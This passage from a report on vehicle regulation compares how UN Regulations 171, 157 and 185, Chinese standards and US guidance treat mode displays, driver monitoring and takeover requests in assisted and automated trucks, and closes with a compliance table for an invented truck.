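The manufacturer must have "strategies to ensure mode awareness" to address confusion within the Level 2 system itself, and it demonstrates this by meeting the rules on driver information, monitoring and warnings. That provision does not require the manufacturer to measure whether drivers know the mode. UNECE says it uses "shall be designed to" for requirements that an authority can check more easily by examining the design than by testing performance. Such an examination could miss problems like those the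 TNO team found only by driving a car already on sale.

Some of the most useful provisions concern the automation and its controls. The controls must be easy to tell apart, which might keep a driver from mistaking the automation lever for the indicator. When the driver switches the system off, it must not fall back to another system that keeps controlling speed or steering. This prevents one form of partial drop-out.

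Other forms of mode confusion remain possible. Turning the wheel must override the automatic steering, but the regulation does not require speed control to stop too. After the driver brakes, speed control may resume only when the driver takes a separate action, but after the driver presses the accelerator, it must resume by itself. Eom and Lee's redesign removed this difference between the pedals, but because the regulation makes the difference compulsory, drivers can at least expect the same behaviour from every approved truck.

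The original rules also require the system to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. It must show a request to hold the wheel within five seconds of the driver letting go, or ten if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. If the driver does not respond, the system must add a sound or vibration within another ten seconds. The Teslas that Banks and colleagues studied took 75 seconds to reach that stage.

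When a driver looks away for five seconds, the system must show a request to look up, normally with a signal to another sense. Looking at the instrument panel does not count as looking at the road, so studying the mode display for five seconds would also trigger the request. A glance back at the road must last at least 0.2 seconds to count, the same threshold as in the Ford that crashed in San Antonio. But the regulation also requires a strategy for drivers who repeatedly look away for short periods, and the NTSB later recommended such a strategy to Ford.

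### Hands-off driving and the amendments

In the original regulation, the sections on hands-off driving and on manoeuvres started by the system were blank. A first supplement took effect in June 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. Two numbered series of amendments have followed, and the forum adopted the second in June 2026 (UNECE, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026).

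UNECE's *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) describes the argument over this second series. Norway welcomed the series' better driver monitoring but warned that more hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres "may make DCAS too close to ADS", meaning that Level 2 could resemble Level 3 and above. China asked whether anyone had evaluated safety under the earlier rules before extending them. The task force's chair replied that each series added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies.

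The British review gives some support to Norway's concern. In the French simulator study, drivers with their hands on the wheel felt responsible, while those driving hands-off felt more like passengers. If a truck allows hands-off driving at both Level 2 and Level 3, its driver loses a physical reminder of which level is active and has to rely more on the display.

UNECE's *UN R171* (2026), a proposal from April, would loosen the rules further by letting systems approved under the first series omit hands-on requests at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads. France objected that this category of road was meant only for the second series. The working party amended the proposal in May and sent it for a vote in November.

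### Regulation 157 and Level 3

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping at Level 3. It originally applied only to passenger cars at up to 60 km/h. Countries later extended it to trucks and buses, and raised the limit to 130 km/h for cars and light commercial vehicles.

UN Regulation 157 is more specific than Regulation 171 about the mode display. While the system is active, the display must show an image of a steering wheel or vehicle marked "A" or "AUTO", or a standard symbol. The vehicle must also have a signal that is easy to notice in peripheral vision, such as a light on the steering wheel rim, and this signal must change when the vehicle issues a takeover request. Van den Beukel and colleagues found that drivers noticed a glow more often than an icon, which supports this approach.

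The vehicle removes the symbol to show that the system has switched off. The pilots Sarter and Woods studied were slow to notice this kind of change, but the regulation also requires a sound unless the takeover request already included one. This exception makes sense when a driver deliberately responds to the request, but less sense when a driver takes over and expects the vehicle to return to Level 2, as two drivers did in the Gothenburg road study.

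A takeover request must combine a visual signal with sound or vibration, and must intensify within four seconds. The vehicle must normally give the driver at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. Richardson and colleagues gave truck drivers the same ten seconds but did not time their responses.

### A wider UN regulation and China's standards

In June 2026 the UN forum approved what *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. One of them, UN Regulation 185, covers trucks of every weight (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The United Nations notified its members of the regulation on July 30, and it will come into force six months later unless more than a fifth of them object (United Nations, 2026).

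UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the new rules depend less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use. This approach could help with mode confusion, because a manufacturer might have to answer for drivers' mistakes on the road. The approach also leaves more to the judgement of the manufacturer and the approval authority.

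Countries are still discussing how a vehicle should hand back control. A proposal from Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would drop the requirement that the user be touching the steering wheel and require only that they be in a position to operate the controls. The vehicle would also suspend other activities as soon as the handover began.

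China published a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems on July 30, 2026. It covers trucks and will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In 2025, China's industry ministry published a draft of a separate standard for combined driver assistance, China's term for Level 2. UNECE reports that this standard was still in development in January 2026.

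### The United States and test vehicles

The United States does not apply the UN regulations on type approval, but it takes part in a parallel agreement under which countries adopted a global technical regulation on automated driving in June 2026. NHTSA had asked for public comments on a draft that covered "the safety of interactions between the User and ADS", according to the Federal Register. Any binding American requirement would still need its own federal rule.

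Federal guidance on displays is currently voluntary. NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* (2017) advises that systems at Level 3 or above show whether they are working properly, engaged, unavailable, malfunctioning or requesting a takeover. The guidance covers heavy trucks but not Level 2 systems. In October 2026, while working on an update to the guidance, NHTSA gave UN negotiators a list of topics that included human-machine interfaces. GlobalAutoRegs reproduces the list. NHTSA can also order a recall if a display or control makes a vehicle unsafe, and it used its powers to press for changes to Tesla's Autosteer.

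States can add requirements. California's vehicle code requires automated vehicles offered to the public to have a light or other visual indicator in the cabin that shows when the automation is engaged, and to alert the operator when a failure is detected. These rules do not cover Level 2 assistance.

Companies testing prototypes can follow SAE J3018, a recommended practice revised in 2020. It deals mainly with choosing, training and managing safety drivers, and does not prescribe standard mode symbols. Companies can therefore decide what their safety drivers see, as TuSimple did with its five-state display. A safety driver who moves to another company may have to learn new symbols.

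### Checking a truck with one green icon

The provisions can be applied to the invented truck from the theory section, whose single "on" icon is now green. Suppose lane centring has just stopped detecting the lane markings and gone into stand-by, but the icon stays lit because speed control is still active.

| Provision | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ISO colour convention | Meets | Green indicates normal operation, and speed control is working |
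| Jalaeian and colleagues: mode always visible | Partly meets | The icon is always in view but looks the same in two modes |
| Jalaeian and colleagues: clear notice of changes | Fails | The icon does not change when steering stops |
| Regulation 171: show active or stand-by | Fails | The driver cannot see that lane centring is in stand-by |
| Regulation 171: report that a limit has been reached | Fails | Nothing tells the driver about the missing markings |
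| Regulation 171: state any action needed | Fails | Nothing tells the driver to steer |
| Regulation 171: differ from a higher-level indicator | Depends | It fails only if the truck also has a higher-level system with a similar icon |
| Regulation 157 | Does not apply | The truck has no Level 3 feature |
| US federal standards | Nothing to fail | They do not specify a Level 2 mode display |

The truck could not gain approval under Regulation 171 with this display, but an American manufacturer would not violate any federal display standard by selling the truck.

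The truck would meet the three requirements of Regulation 171 that it failed if the manufacturer added a steering-wheel symbol that is green while the truck is steering and grey in stand-by, a chime when steering stops, and the message "Steer now: no lane markings". The symbol alone could satisfy the requirement to show whether the system is active or in stand-by. But most people without training struggled to read a very similar symbol in the Mercedes in the IIHS study. An authority could reject such a symbol because the regulation also requires signals to be "unambiguous", but the rules on driver information do not say how many drivers must understand it.
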